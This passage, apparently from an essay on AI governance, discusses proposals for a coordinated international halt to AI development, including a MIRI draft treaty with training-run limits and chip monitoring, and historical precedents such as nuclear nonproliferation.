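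The SAFE AI draft comes closest to controlling the pace of development. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it would bind only those within reach of American law. Dafoe's theory predicts trouble for any country that slows down alone while its rivals continue. It does not rule out an agreement, since rivals that all slow down together need not lose ground to one another.

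Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed such an agreement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, which they call an "Off Switch", and they expect governments to use it for a coordinated halt. The institute's draft treaty, published in November 2025 and still a proposal, would be led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of large collections of AI chips.

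The means to halt AI development would be valuable even if governments disagreed about when to use them. At present, a government convinced of the danger could stop its own companies but would have no reliable way to check that others had stopped too. Monitoring would have to be in place before a halt, and it takes years to build.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether rivals would agree to an AI halt. Milner and Solstad report that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War, when they held much of the world's power. The production of advanced AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies, as CFC production was, which gives inspectors fewer places to watch. But the two superpowers mainly kept nuclear weapons from other countries while building up their own, whereas an AI halt would require the leading states to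 restrain themselves.

A halt to development also wouldn't reduce anyone's dependence on the AI already in use. Companies could go on replacing people with existing models for years. If governments had to shut those models down as well, they would need hospitals, banks and power companies that could work without them, and staff who had practised doing so.
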